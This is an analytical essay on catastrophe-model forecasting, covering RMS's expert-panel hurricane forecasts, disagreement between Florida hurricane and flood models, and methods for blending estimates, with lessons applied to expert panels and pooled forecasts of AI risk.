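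The other two main vendors, AIR and EQECAT, had doubts about promoting five-year forecasts, but both produced their own. Clark, who had left AIR by then, compared the three in Risk Management (2009), a publication for actuaries. AIR's first version raised estimated losses by 40%, about as much as RMS's. The two results were not fully independent, because AIR's outside reviewers, Emanuel and Elsner, were two of the four scientists on the RMS panel. In 2007 AIR dropped its forecast of sea temperatures and instead estimated losses for a typical year with a warm ocean, which reduced the increase to 16%. EQECAT kept its increase at 35 to 37%. AIR Worldwide's *The Near-Term Fallacy* later called five-year loss forecasts of this kind "scientifically unsound", though AIR was also criticising a competitor's product.

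### Later panels

RMS responded to some of the early problems when it convened a second panel in October 2006. This panel had seven members, three of them from the first panel, and met for a full day. They considered statistical models that RMS had developed since the first panel and discussed regional patterns. Most of their main results were within 1 or 2% of the first panel's. Claims Journal (2007) reported that RMS again left its rates unchanged after a third round in 2007. These repeated results are weaker support for the rates than they seem, because RMS convened every panel and supplied much of the material.

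In 2008 RMS asked seven specialists to judge 39 forecasting models. Each specialist distributed 30 tiddlywinks among the models. The forecast fell from 0.9 to 0.8 major landfalls a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, concluded that "a group of monkeys" could have done the job, because he got almost the same forecast when he replaced the specialists' choices with random numbers.

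Pielke's test suggests that the list of models had largely determined the result before the specialists voted, though it does not show that the forecast was wrong. Pielke thought the list was biased upwards. RMS said the panel could use the long-run average instead, but Pielke said the organisers strongly discouraged this.

Pielke also objected that many of RMS's clients could gain from higher estimates. No one has shown that this affected the estimates, but a broker told St. John that many clients had adopted the forecast quickly when it raised estimated losses and "set aside" the reduction. RMS skipped its panel after the quiet 2009 season and had removed the experts from its method by autumn 2010, before a wider revision of the model in 2011.

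### The forecast against events

The first forecast covered 2006 to 2010. The table compares it with the long-run average and with what happened.

| 2006–2010 | Long-run average | RMS forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane landfalls | 8.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Major hurricane landfalls | 3.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Insured losses ($ billion) | 50 | 67.2 | 15.2 |

None of the four hurricanes struck Florida. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported the loss figures, which come from Clark's consulting firm. The firm applied each vendor's percentage increase to an assumed average of $10 billion a year, and adjusted the RMS figure for a reduction that RMS made in 2009. EQECAT's forecast was $68.2 billion and AIR's was $60.4 billion.

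RMS's forecast was $52 billion too high, but the long-run average would also have been about $35 billion too high, so most of the overestimate would have occurred without the panel. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of four or fewer landfalls was about 2% under the forecast and 7% under the long-run average. This is evidence for the average over the forecast, but it isn't conclusive.

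The vendors replied to Clark in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). RMS said that its forecast described the average over many five-year periods. That is a fair description of a probability, but 2006 to 2010 happened only once, and RMS revised its method before a second five-year period had passed. EQECAT pointed out that annual losses averaged about $3 billion from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, which was above the vendors' forecasts. But the vendors made those forecasts after the 2004 and 2005 seasons, and partly because of them, so losses from those two seasons are not evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

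The bad result does not refute RMS's scientific argument. If the climate is changing, an average since 1900 may be the wrong estimate for the next five years, and a quiet period does not show that it was right. But RMS lacked evidence that its panel could do better than that average. By 2010 Emanuel doubted that anyone could credibly predict major hurricanes five years ahead, although Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

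### Rules for panels on AI risk

People who estimate AI risk depend on expert judgement even more than RMS did, and the Bermuda case supports several rules for using it. Organisers of an expert panel should publish how they chose the experts, who declined, who paid, and the exact questions and background material. Murray and colleagues disclosed how few of the cybersecurity experts they approached took part, so a reviewer at least knows that the others might have answered differently. If the experts choose from a list of models or scenarios, the organisers should publish the list and say who drew it up. They can also repeat Pielke's test by replacing the experts' choices with random ones.

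They should also show the results under other panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. By comparison, the Bermuda panel raised the rate of major landfalls by only about a third. Recalculating an estimate without each expert in turn takes little work and can show whether it depends on one person, but it cannot show what people outside the panel think. Someone other than the original organiser should choose a second panel to find that out.

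Organisers should publish a simple baseline alongside the panel's estimate. Pielke recommended this for hurricanes, with any departure from the historical average stated separately, so that users could see how much of an estimate came from data and how much from judgement. For ransomware, the baseline could be the estimated damage without AI. For harms that have never happened, organisers can only offer an explicit assumption, such as no change from the previous panel's estimate. This would show what the new panel had changed, but it would be less authoritative than an average based on a century of storm records.

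The organisers should decide in advance when they will score the forecast, which data they will use and which baseline it has to beat. Otherwise each side can choose a starting year afterwards, as happened with hurricane losses. No one can usefully score a forecast of human extinction this way, but a panel can also forecast nearer events, such as the number of successful ransomware attacks next year or the date by which an AI system will complete a specified task. Five years is probably too long to wait for AI, because developers will have replaced the systems the experts were asked about.

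## Measuring how far competing models disagree

RMS and its critics could compare their hurricane forecasts because both predicted the number of landfalls on the same coast over the same five years. Many comparisons of risk estimates lack such a common basis. If two estimates cover different buildings or different kinds of loss, the gap between them reflects that difference as well as any disagreement about the risk.

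### The same question about the same property

Users of catastrophe models can define losses in many ways, which can make models seem to disagree when they don't. One user may count the full cost of the damage, while another counts only what the insurer pays after deductibles. Users of RMS's hurricane model can include or exclude storm surge damage. In slides for the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission's *Full Commission Meeting* (2011), RMS defined two kinds of exceedance probability. One is the chance that the largest single event in a year costs more than a given amount, and the other is the chance that all the year's events together do. The 100-year loss is at least as high under the second definition as under the first, so two vendors with identical models could seem to disagree if they used different definitions.

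Dividing losses by insured value adjusts for a portfolio's size but not its location. Suppose a flood model gives a loss cost of $10 per $1,000 of insured value inside the floodplain and $1 outside it. The same model would then give an overall loss cost of $5.50 for a portfolio with half its value in the floodplain and $1.90 for one with a tenth of its value there.

Florida avoids most of these problems for hurricanes by making every vendor report loss costs, without deductibles, for the same types of home in each ZIP code.

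### Seven hurricane models in Florida

Heitfield used these reports to measure how far the seven accepted models disagreed. The measure was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the models' estimates divided by their mean. Suppose seven models put the loss cost in one ZIP code at $2, $3, $4, $4, $4, $5 and $6 per $1,000. The mean is $4 and the standard deviation is about $1.29, so the coefficient of variation is 0.32. Because the dollars cancel out, disagreement about a safe inland town can be compared with disagreement about an exposed stretch of coast.

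The invented ZIP code is close to the real average. Across 560 Florida ZIP codes, the mean coefficient of variation was 0.337 in 2019 and 0.311 in 2021, and the average loss cost was a little over $4 per $1,000. In 2021 the coefficient ranged from 0.153 to 0.622, with half the ZIP codes between 0.244 and 0.359. In the invented ZIP code, a $400,000 house has an expected yearly hurricane loss of $800 under the lowest model and $2,400 under the highest, and a regulator that had accepted both models would have no obvious reason to prefer either.

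Heitfield studied how disagreement affects premiums, so the sample includes only the 560 ZIP codes with published data on insurance prices. Those ZIP codes contain 76% of Florida's population but leave out much of the rural Panhandle, so the averages may not describe thinly populated areas.

The models mostly agreed about which places were dangerous, but not about how dangerous they were. Some showed risk rising steeply from north to south, while others showed a gentler change. They also differed over how much safer inland areas were than the coast. For ZIP codes in the riskiest quarter of the state, the lowest estimates were similar to the average estimates for the next quarter, so changing the model could move a ZIP code from the riskiest quarter to the next.

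Some vendors made major changes to their models between 2019 and 2021, and the typical disagreement fell. That doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, because models also move closer together when their builders adopt the same mistaken idea. Weinkle made the general point that agreement between models means little unless they are independent, and these seven models all start from the same storm database.

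### Whether assumptions or data cause the spread

Heitfield argues, mainly by elimination, that the models disagree because of their assumptions, as the vendors all have much the same data. The vendors' documents support this argument because they describe different methods at every stage of the calculation. But Heitfield worked from documents and results, not from the models themselves. A direct test would run one vendor's winds through another vendor's damage curves and measure how much of the difference in their results disappeared.

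The argument is stronger for storms than for damage. In 2011 AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, told Insurance Journal that every company began with "the same raw data" about past hurricanes, and that results differed because of scientific judgement and methods of validation. That year RMS told Louisiana's regulators that the models also differed because vendors had different amounts of insurance claims data, and that it had far more than any competitor. Both companies were promoting their products. But if RMS was even partly right, private data cause some of the spread, and vendors could reduce it by sharing claims data, though this would not settle a disagreement about how to interpret the storm record.

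Comparing one component shows how such a disagreement arises. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) reports how much RMS and AIR raised landfall rates to account for a warm Atlantic. RMS forecast sea temperatures and derived hurricane rates from them. AIR divided 1900 to 2007 into 60 warm years and 48 cool ones and used the warm ones. Nationally, RMS raised the landfall rate by 21% and AIR by 10%. The regional differences for major hurricanes were larger.

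| Region | RMS increase in major landfalls | AIR increase in major landfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf coast | 33% | 10% |
| Southeast | 58% | 29% |
| Northeast | 25% | 1% |
| Florida's east coast | 61% | 13% |

AIR's 95% confidence intervals were wide enough to include RMS's rates for the Southeast, the Northeast and the country as a whole, but not its rate for the Gulf. Each region has had so few major hurricanes that the record does not rule out either method.

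### A range from $33 billion to $192 billion

*The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) reported a much wider spread. Five models put the 100-year hurricane loss between $33 billion and $192 billion, according to *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026). This range does not necessarily mean that one vendor's estimate was almost six times another's.

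The range probably includes the models' margins of error as well as the differences between their central estimates. Dusseau and colleagues describe it as a 95% confidence band. In an earlier calculation for a single portfolio, Weinkle gave a range of $18 billion to $146 billion "with 95% confidence" and called it an uncertainty range. This wording suggests that the lower figure is the bottom of one model's margin of error and the upper figure is the top of another's. The five central estimates would then be closer together than the two ends of the range.

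A single model's margin of error can be wide. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2011) recalled estimating in 1999 that, for an insurer operating across the United States, the true 100-year loss had a 68% chance of lying between 50% and 230% of the model's figure. If a model gave $80 billion, that interval would run from $40 billion to $184 billion, which is nearly as wide as the range for all five models. Guy Carpenter said that better modelling had since narrowed the interval.

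A useful comparison therefore lists each model's central estimate and margin of error separately. The central estimates alone understate the uncertainty, but only part of the $159 billion is disagreement between vendors.

Weinkle and Pielke also argued that modellers' preferences about outcomes influence their choices where the science is unsettled, so that models become "politically stylized views" of risk. A wide range of estimates across models is equally consistent with this and with vendors making honest choices from limited evidence.

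### Florida flood models

Dusseau and colleagues compared average annual losses from flood models, about which much less information is public. Their Florida figures come from two sources.

| Model | Loss cost per $1,000 | Losses counted | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Public Flood Loss Model | $1.81 | Ground-up | Modeller's own set |
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 | Ground-up | Modeller's own set |
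| Aon | $2.20 | Ground-up | Modeller's own set |
| KatRisk | $2.75 | After deductibles | Federal flood programme |
| Verisk | $2.26 | After deductibles | Federal flood programme |

The five figures have a coefficient of variation of about 0.54. Without the estimate from Karen Clark & Company, Clark's later firm, the coefficient falls to 0.17. A single summary number would not show that four of the models are fairly close together and one is far from the rest.

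The five models used different sets of property. Dusseau and colleagues still think the comparison is valid, because all the modellers drew on federal flood policies to build their sets and because a loss cost adjusts for differences in total value. But a loss cost doesn't adjust for differences in location, as the floodplain example shows. The models also define loss differently. KatRisk's and Verisk's figures would be higher if they counted the full damage, so the 3% gap between Aon and Verisk is partly a coincidence.

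Such differences are unlikely to explain an estimate one-thirteenth of Verisk's. Dusseau and colleagues point to two features of the Karen Clark & Company model. First, its damage curves are lower, so a building in 15 feet of inland floodwater loses 56.8% of its value, compared with 72% in the public model and 73.7% in Aon's. Second, it calculates storm surge by a "bathtub" method, which treats connected land below a chosen peak water height as flooded and doesn't simulate how the water moves.

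On those figures, the damage curves cannot account for most of the gap, because Aon's damage at 15 feet is only 1.3 times as high. The curves might differ more in shallow water, and the surge method might matter more, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Finding out would require changing one component at a time and rerunning the model.

Similar state totals can also hide local disagreement. Dusseau and colleagues compared the models' loss costs by ZIP code using R-squared, the share of the variation in one model's loss costs that a straight-line relationship with another's accounts for. The best match was between Aon and the public model, at 0.47, although their state totals differed by only about a fifth. The worst was between Aon and Karen Clark & Company, at 0.10. In some ZIP codes, one model's loss cost was near zero and another's was almost $100. Such differences cancel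 out in the state total, which helps an insurer with policies across the state but not a person deciding whether to buy a particular house.

R-squared has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure differences in overall level. If one model's estimates were exactly a tenth of another's in every ZIP code, their R-squared would be 1. A reviewer needs to compare both the totals and the local pattern.

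### The 2011 RMS revision

Estimates also differ between versions of a single vendor's model. In 2011 RMS released version 11 of its American hurricane model, the first version since 2003 to revise every component. RMS told Louisiana's regulators that its estimate of the state's average annual loss had risen from $710 million in version 10 to $1,066 million in version 11. The coefficient of variation between the two estimates is 0.28, only slightly below the typical figure for Florida's seven models.

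The main cause of the increase in Louisiana was a new calculation of how quickly hurricanes weaken over land. Storms in the new model stayed strong further inland, where the old model had shown little risk. RMS had also revised its damage curves using new claims, especially from Hurricane Ike in 2008. It left the landfall rate unchanged, so the increase did not come from more frequent storms.

The same revision looked larger or smaller depending on what people measured, and the table gives several figures for it. The Florida figures come from Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011) and a later Insurance Journal report. The figures for the 100-year loss and for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, come from Nakada (2011), *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS*.

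| Measure | Change from version 10 to version 11 |
|---|---|
| Expected losses, all of Florida | +6.5% |
| Modelled losses of most insurers in Florida | +50% to 70% |
| Average annual loss, all of Louisiana | +50% |
| 100-year loss, whole industry | about +50% |
| Expected loss on hurricane catastrophe bonds | about +100% |
| Caddo Parish, inland Louisiana | +8,402% |
| Cameron Parish, coastal Louisiana | −9% |

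The first two rows seem to conflict. One likely reason is that a count of companies gives a small insurer as much weight as a large one, and the companies with the biggest increases covered homes 10 to 50 miles inland. Florida's large state-backed insurer saw little change. Louisiana's officials noticed the same problem in an RMS chart with changes ranging from a fall of 50% to a rise of nearly 350%, and RMS agreed that the chart gave every portfolio equal weight.

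The figure for Caddo Parish is so high because the old estimate was almost zero. In RMS's hypothetical example, a homeowner's total premium there would rise by only 4%.

Even for one portfolio, the same change can sound moderate or severe depending on how it is measured. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance noted that the 100-year loss had risen by 50%, but that the probability of exceeding the old 100-year loss had risen by 150%. That probability went from 1% to 2.5% a year, which made the old 100-year loss a 40-year loss.

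A Louisiana regulator told RMS that its old model had been "off by 50%". RMS denied that it had been wrong and said that new data and science had changed its view. Lee told Insurance Journal that AIR's view had not changed, and that a dramatic change between versions should make users suspicious. Lee was criticising a competitor, and a model that never changes may leave out new evidence. But an actuary in Florida had a similar worry and told Weinkle, "All we know is that the models are wrong."

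The revision affected people who relied on a single model. Standard & Poor's downgraded 11 catastrophe bonds that RMS had originally modelled. According to Nakada, who worked for RMS, the agency did not ask for RMS's figures on bonds that AIR had modelled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings. Bond prices hardly moved, and Nakada thought this was because investors trusted the models to show which bonds were riskier but used something else to decide how much return to demand.

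Comparing models at a single date can understate the uncertainty. Agreement between vendors today may not last if one vendor's next version could change its estimate by half. A reviewer can check for this by asking each vendor for its past estimates of the same portfolio and the reason for each change.

### Disagreement between AI forecasters

People who estimate AI risk are often answering different questions. One person may be giving the chance of human extinction this century, and another the chance of any large disaster in the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave everyone the same definition and date, and the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. These forecasts predate all of today's leading AI systems, so they show how informed people disagreed in 2022, not what they think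 now.

The institute looked for the causes of such gaps in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, and asked them to find out why they differed. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how far forecasters in general disagree.

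For small probabilities like these, the ratio between two estimates is more informative than the coefficient of variation, which cannot exceed 1.41 for two estimates, however far apart they are. The higher median is 8 times the lower one in the tournament and 167 times the lower one in the later study, but the coefficient of variation rises only from 1.10 to 1.40.

Neither group in the later study moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds about the longer term. Learning the answer to one of the best they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The two groups were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. That question included large falls in population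 and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

This suggests that the gap lies mostly in assumptions, as with the hurricane models. The participants had weeks to share evidence, and they did not expect near-term facts to resolve much of their disagreement. They seem to have differed over how quickly AI would transform the world and how well people would respond. This evidence is weaker than Heitfield's because forecasters, unlike hurricane vendors, don't have to document the components of their estimates, and can reach 20% or 0.12% without any.

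Forecasters could make their assumptions easier to compare by dividing the risk into the same steps. In this invented example, two forecasters estimate the probability of each of three steps, given that the previous step has happened.

| Step | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds very powerful AI by 2100 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 14% |
| People lose control of it | 50% | 5% | 10 | 45% |
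| The loss of control causes a catastrophe | 50% | 6% | 8.3 | 41% |
| All three | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 100% |

The ratios multiply to 167, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 167, and dividing each step's logarithm by that total gives the step's share of the gap. If the two forecasters agreed completely about when powerful AI will arrive, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 83, so they would do better to discuss whether people will lose control of it. Dividing up the gap this way is equivalent to exchanging components between two hurricane models, and it takes almost no work.

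Comparing forecasts step by step works only if both forecasters accept the steps and mean the same thing by them. A sceptic might think that people would lose control of AI gradually and regain it several times, which the table doesn't allow for. Narrower risks are easier to compare this way. When Murray and colleagues compared human experts with a language model on ransomware, they could see that the two disagreed mainly about quantities, not probabilities.

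### One AI disaster scenario for every insurer

Another way to get comparable estimates is to ask many organisations to assess the same imaginary disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing this for AI through the insurance industry, using the US terrorism insurance programme as a model. Carpenter was also the first author of *Dark Speculation*, which cited the programme as a precedent.

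Each year the Treasury Department publishes a detailed scenario of a terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. A contractor combines the insurers' answers and removes the companies' names before the Treasury sees them.

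Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in a 2023 scenario exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Running the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would produce loss estimates, which existing war games do not, and that writing the scenarios would itself help officials think of countermeasures.

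The exercise would be useful for adding up insured losses, but in its present form it would not measure disagreement, because each insurer applies the same scenario to its own policies. If one insurer reports a loss of $2 billion and another $50 million, the first may insure more data centres. Combining the answers removes any evidence of disagreement they contained. The total also leaves out uninsured harm, which could be most of the harm in a catastrophe.

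Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An insurer that has to assume the disaster has happened cannot discount it for being implausible. It could report an enormous loss from an almost impossible event, and the published figure might increase people's fears.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes might spread much further than a terrorist attack and that one might trigger others. They reply that many of the resulting losses would resemble ones insurers already study, such as those from a cyberattack, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. The comparison with terrorism is weaker than it looks, because the government agreed to pay most of the largest terrorism losses. The comparison with losses insurers already study is reasonable for cyberattacks,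 but a scenario that fixes the length of the outage assumes how long the damage would last, which is one of the hardest things to estimate about an AI-assisted attack.

The Treasury could correct several of these faults. It could ask insurers to price the same imaginary portfolio as well as their own, and publish the spread of their answers. It could leave the length of the outage open and ask for a range. A separate group could estimate the scenario's yearly probability, as *Dark Speculation* proposed. The Treasury would also need to ask which software each insurer had used. Moody's, which now owns RMS, is developing a tool that sorts losses into the terrorism programme's categories. If most insurers relied on one such tool, 700 similar answers would provide little more evidence than a single answer.

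## Combining several estimates into one

An insurer may license four hurricane models but can charge only one price for a policy. Insurers usually solve this by blending, which means combining the outputs of several catastrophe models into one estimate. The result depends on what the insurer averages and how much weight it gives each model. Its accuracy also depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

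### Averaging losses and averaging probabilities

There are two standard blends. Severity blending averages the models' losses at each return period, and frequency blending averages their probabilities of exceeding each loss. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give formulas equivalent to these:

severity blend: L(r) = w × L₁(r) + (1 − w) × L₂(r)

frequency blend: P(x) = w × P₁(x) + (1 − w) × P₂(x)

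Here L₁(r) is the first model's loss at return period r, P₁(x) is its probability that losses will exceed x, and w is its weight.

For the invented insurer with five possible hurricanes, the two vendors estimate the 100-year loss at $600 million and $250 million because they disagree about how likely the largest storms are. The severity blend averages these losses with equal weights to get $425 million, a loss that no storm in either event set would cause. The frequency blend instead averages the vendors' probabilities of a loss above $250 million, which are 1.2% and 0.6%, to get 0.9%. That is below 1%, so the blended 100-year loss is $250 million. At 500 years, the severity blend gives the lower loss, $800 million compared with $1,000 million from the frequency blend.

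Both blends give an average annual loss of $16.3 million, halfway between the vendors' figures. An insurer that needs only a loss cost can therefore average the models' loss costs directly. This is common in setting rates, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2015).

The choice of blend matters for reinsurance. Suppose a contract pays all losses above $500 million. Its expected yearly cost is $2.8 million under one vendor's model and $1.4 million under the other's. The frequency blend gives the average, $2.1 million, but the severity blend gives $1.8 million, because it averages away some of the extreme losses before applying the contract. For a contract like this, the severity blend can never give the higher figure. A reinsurer that thought either vendor could be right would charge too little if it used the severity blend.

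Frequency blending misleads when one model's extreme losses are a mistake. If the true yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.1% and one of two equally weighted models gives 2%, the blend gives at least 1%, however good the other model is. In *Catastrophe Model Blending*, Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) prefer frequency blending for adding up an insurer's catastrophe risks, but they explain the appeal of severity blending. If two equally good models give losses of 100 and 200, the true loss is probably between them, and 150 is unlikely to be badly wrong.

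An analyst can make a frequency blend by drawing simulated years from each model. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) gives the example of a 70/30 blend with 7,000 years from one model and 3,000 from another. The blend keeps whole events, so the analyst can apply reinsurance terms to each storm. But the weights cannot change with the return period, and they are hard to vary by region. If an insurer trusts one model in Florida and another in Georgia, it has no simple way to represent a hurricane that hits both states.

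### Which mean to use for AI forecasts

An analyst who blends two models' probabilities "50–50" still has to choose a kind of mean, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the models give a certain loss yearly probabilities of 1% and 0.2%. The arithmetic mean is 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.45%, or 1 in 224. Guy Carpenter mentions averaging return periods as another option, which gives 1 in 300.

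AI forecasts differ by much larger ratios, so the choice of mean matters more. The last two rows of this table use the median forecasts of human extinction or existential catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's two studies.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mean of the "1 in N" figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane models (invented): 1% and 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.33% |
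| AI forecasters (invented): 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| AI experts and superforecasters: 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.67% |
| Concerned and sceptical groups: 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.24% |

The best argument for geometric pooling is that errors in AI risk estimates are probably multiplicative, because many of these estimates are products of several uncertain factors. If the true risk is 1%, forecasts of 10% and 0.1% are each wrong by a factor of ten. Their geometric mean is 1%, while their arithmetic mean is about 5%. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026), on commercial insurance pricing, likewise describes geometric blending as natural for models that multiply factors together.

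Geometric pooling also gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Roussos (2017) objects that averaging is incompatible with Bayesianism, a theory of how to revise probabilities in response to evidence. Suppose the forecasters at 10% and 0.1% both see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 0.3%, with an arithmetic mean of 12.6%. Updating their original mean of 5.05% on the same evidence gives 13.8%. Pooling with the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.1% either way.

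However, the discrepancy comes from keeping the weights fixed. Calder and colleagues treat each weight as the probability that its model is right. On that view, the forecaster who gave the evidence a higher probability should gain weight, and the arithmetic mean then also comes to 13.8% either way.

Geometric pooling has serious problems of its own. One forecaster who answers 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the others answer. Even adding a forecast of 0.0001% to a pool containing 10% and 0.1% cuts the geometric mean from 1% to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean only falls from 5% to 3.4%. An analyst can set a minimum forecast, but the result then depends on that minimum.

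Pooled estimates for the parts of a risk may also not add up to the pooled estimate for the whole. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe from misuse of AI at 9% and of one from loss of control at 1%, and another gives 1% and 9%. If at most one of these can happen, both forecasters put the total at 10%. The geometric mean is 3% for each kind, which makes 6% in total. Rescaling so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 100% raises this only to 6.25%.

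Whether to use a geometric or an arithmetic mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they share the same assumptions and are making rough guesses at the same quantity, a geometric mean is reasonable. If they have incompatible views of how AI will develop and either could be right, the arithmetic mean is better, because it gives the expected loss across the two views. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups seem closer to having incompatible views. One could use geometric means within each group and an arithmetic mean across the groups, but the result would still depend on how much weight each group gets. Anyone who publishes a pooled AI estimate should also publish the individual forecasts, so that readers can recalculate it.

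### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Averaging reduces error only if the estimates have different errors. For n estimates, each with error variance s², where the errors of any two have correlation r,

variance of the mean = s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The variance of the average falls to s²/n if the correlation r is 0, and stays at s² if r is 1. With seven models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.83s², so the seven models carry as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more such models could never raise that figure above 1.25. The 0.8 is illustrative, since measuring the real correlation would require knowing the true risk.

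A shared error also doesn't show up in the spread of the estimates. With a correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors, the standard deviation across models would be only about 45% of each model's typical error. The seven Florida hurricane models had an average coefficient of variation of 0.31 in 2021. The standard error of their mean would be about 12% if their errors were independent, but about 63% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

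Guy Carpenter also noted that using several models reduces many sources of error, but not the uncertainty in the historical data that all modellers share. Calder and colleagues think frequency blending works better when the models use different data and scientific theories. A reviewer should therefore ask what two models have in common before treating their agreement as confirmation.

AI forecasters also share sources, including papers, benchmark results and often one another's forecasts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a survey of 100 forecasters would be about as informative as two independent forecasts. The problem is probably worse for the language model that researchers prompted to act as five cybersecurity specialists. If the correlation were 0.95, its five sets of answers would be only as informative as 1.04 independent sets. A survey organiser could ask forecasters which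 sources they relied on most and look for people who had used different evidence.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they give an outlier as much influence as any other model. For example, the lowest of the five Florida flood loss costs, $0.17 per $1,000, would count as much as each of the others, which were $1.81, $2.20, $2.26 and $2.75. These figures are only an illustration, because they use different definitions of loss.

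| Method | Combined loss cost per $1,000 | Yearly cost for $250,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | $1.33 | $333 |
| Mean | $1.84 | $460 |
| Median | $2.20 | $550 |
| Mean without the lowest | $2.26 | $564 |

How low the outlier is hardly affects the median but strongly affects the geometric mean. Leaving out the model with the lowest estimate is reasonable only if there is evidence against it besides its disagreement with the others, since models that agree may share an error. But Latchman (2014), writing for the vendor AIR, warned that blending a good model with a poor one would worsen the results. Calder and colleagues would use a clearly superior model on its own.

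Some organisations set weights by rank. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, combined six models for 2026. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) ranks them from lowest to highest expected loss and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The fund's earlier weights for five models were 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, which would give $2.06 for the flood models.

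Ranking limits the influence of outliers without anyone having to judge the vendors, but it would give a correct model a weight of only 5% if the others were all wrong in the same direction. The fund also warned that changing the weights could have a larger effect on estimated losses above the range it covers, and it published a second loss curve with equal weights. The Florida Senate bill *SB 1448* (2026) proposed that the fund average all the models accepted by the state commission.

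Hurricane records are too short for weighting models by past performance to work well. In the invented example, a century without either of the two largest storms would move the vendors' weights only from 50% each to about 35% and 65%.

RMS has weighted the thirteen statistical models in its own hurricane rate forecast by their performance. To test each model, RMS gives it the data from before a certain date, compares its predictions for the following years with what happened, and repeats this for many periods. Roussos pointed out that the results depend on the scoring rule and on which periods the tester chooses. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology lists more than 50 scoring rules and other ways of checking forecasts.

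An insurer can also weight models by how well they suit a particular peril. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) advises basing the weights on the science behind each model, its performance against claims, and tests of the model. Different models can also supply different parts of an estimate. For the federal flood programme, Dusseau and colleagues averaged coastal losses from three vendors but inland losses from only two, because the third vendor's inland figures were not available. Homer and Li caution that blending models component by component takes a great deal of independent research. For AI, an analyst could take the number of attackers from one source and the damage per attack from another, but would have to check that both sources define an attack the same way.

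The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures property on the Texas coast, shows how much the weights can matter. State law requires it to have enough funding for its 50-year loss. *2026 Funding* (Murphy, 2025) listed four models' results and the weights the association had used since 2021, when it was still planning for a 100-year loss. The association later announced its weights for 2026. The table applies each year's weights to the same results for the 50-year loss, including 15% for the cost of handling claims.

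| Season | Weights | 50-year loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RMS 50%, Verisk 50% | 4,522 |
| 2022 | 25% for each of the four models | 4,016 |
| 2023 | RMS 100% | 4,112 |
| 2024 | RMS 75%, Verisk 25% | 4,317 |
| 2025 | Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, Cotality 25% | 3,670 |
| 2026 | Highest and lowest 20% each, the other two 30% each | 3,979 |

Changing only the weights can move the required funding by as much as $852 million. Switching from severity to frequency blending would lower the equal-weight result by only about 1%, because the models' 50-year losses are fairly close together.

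### Florida's rules on averaging

Florida regulates how insurers may average models in rate filings. Section 627.0628 forbids insurers to "modify or adjust" a model that the state commission has accepted. But section 627.062 of the Florida Statutes, *Rate standards* (2025), allows a home insurer to use a straight or weighted average of two or more accepted hurricane models. The insurer must use the same average throughout the state and, if the average is weighted, give the regulator an actuarial justification showing that the resulting rate is reasonable, adequate and fair.

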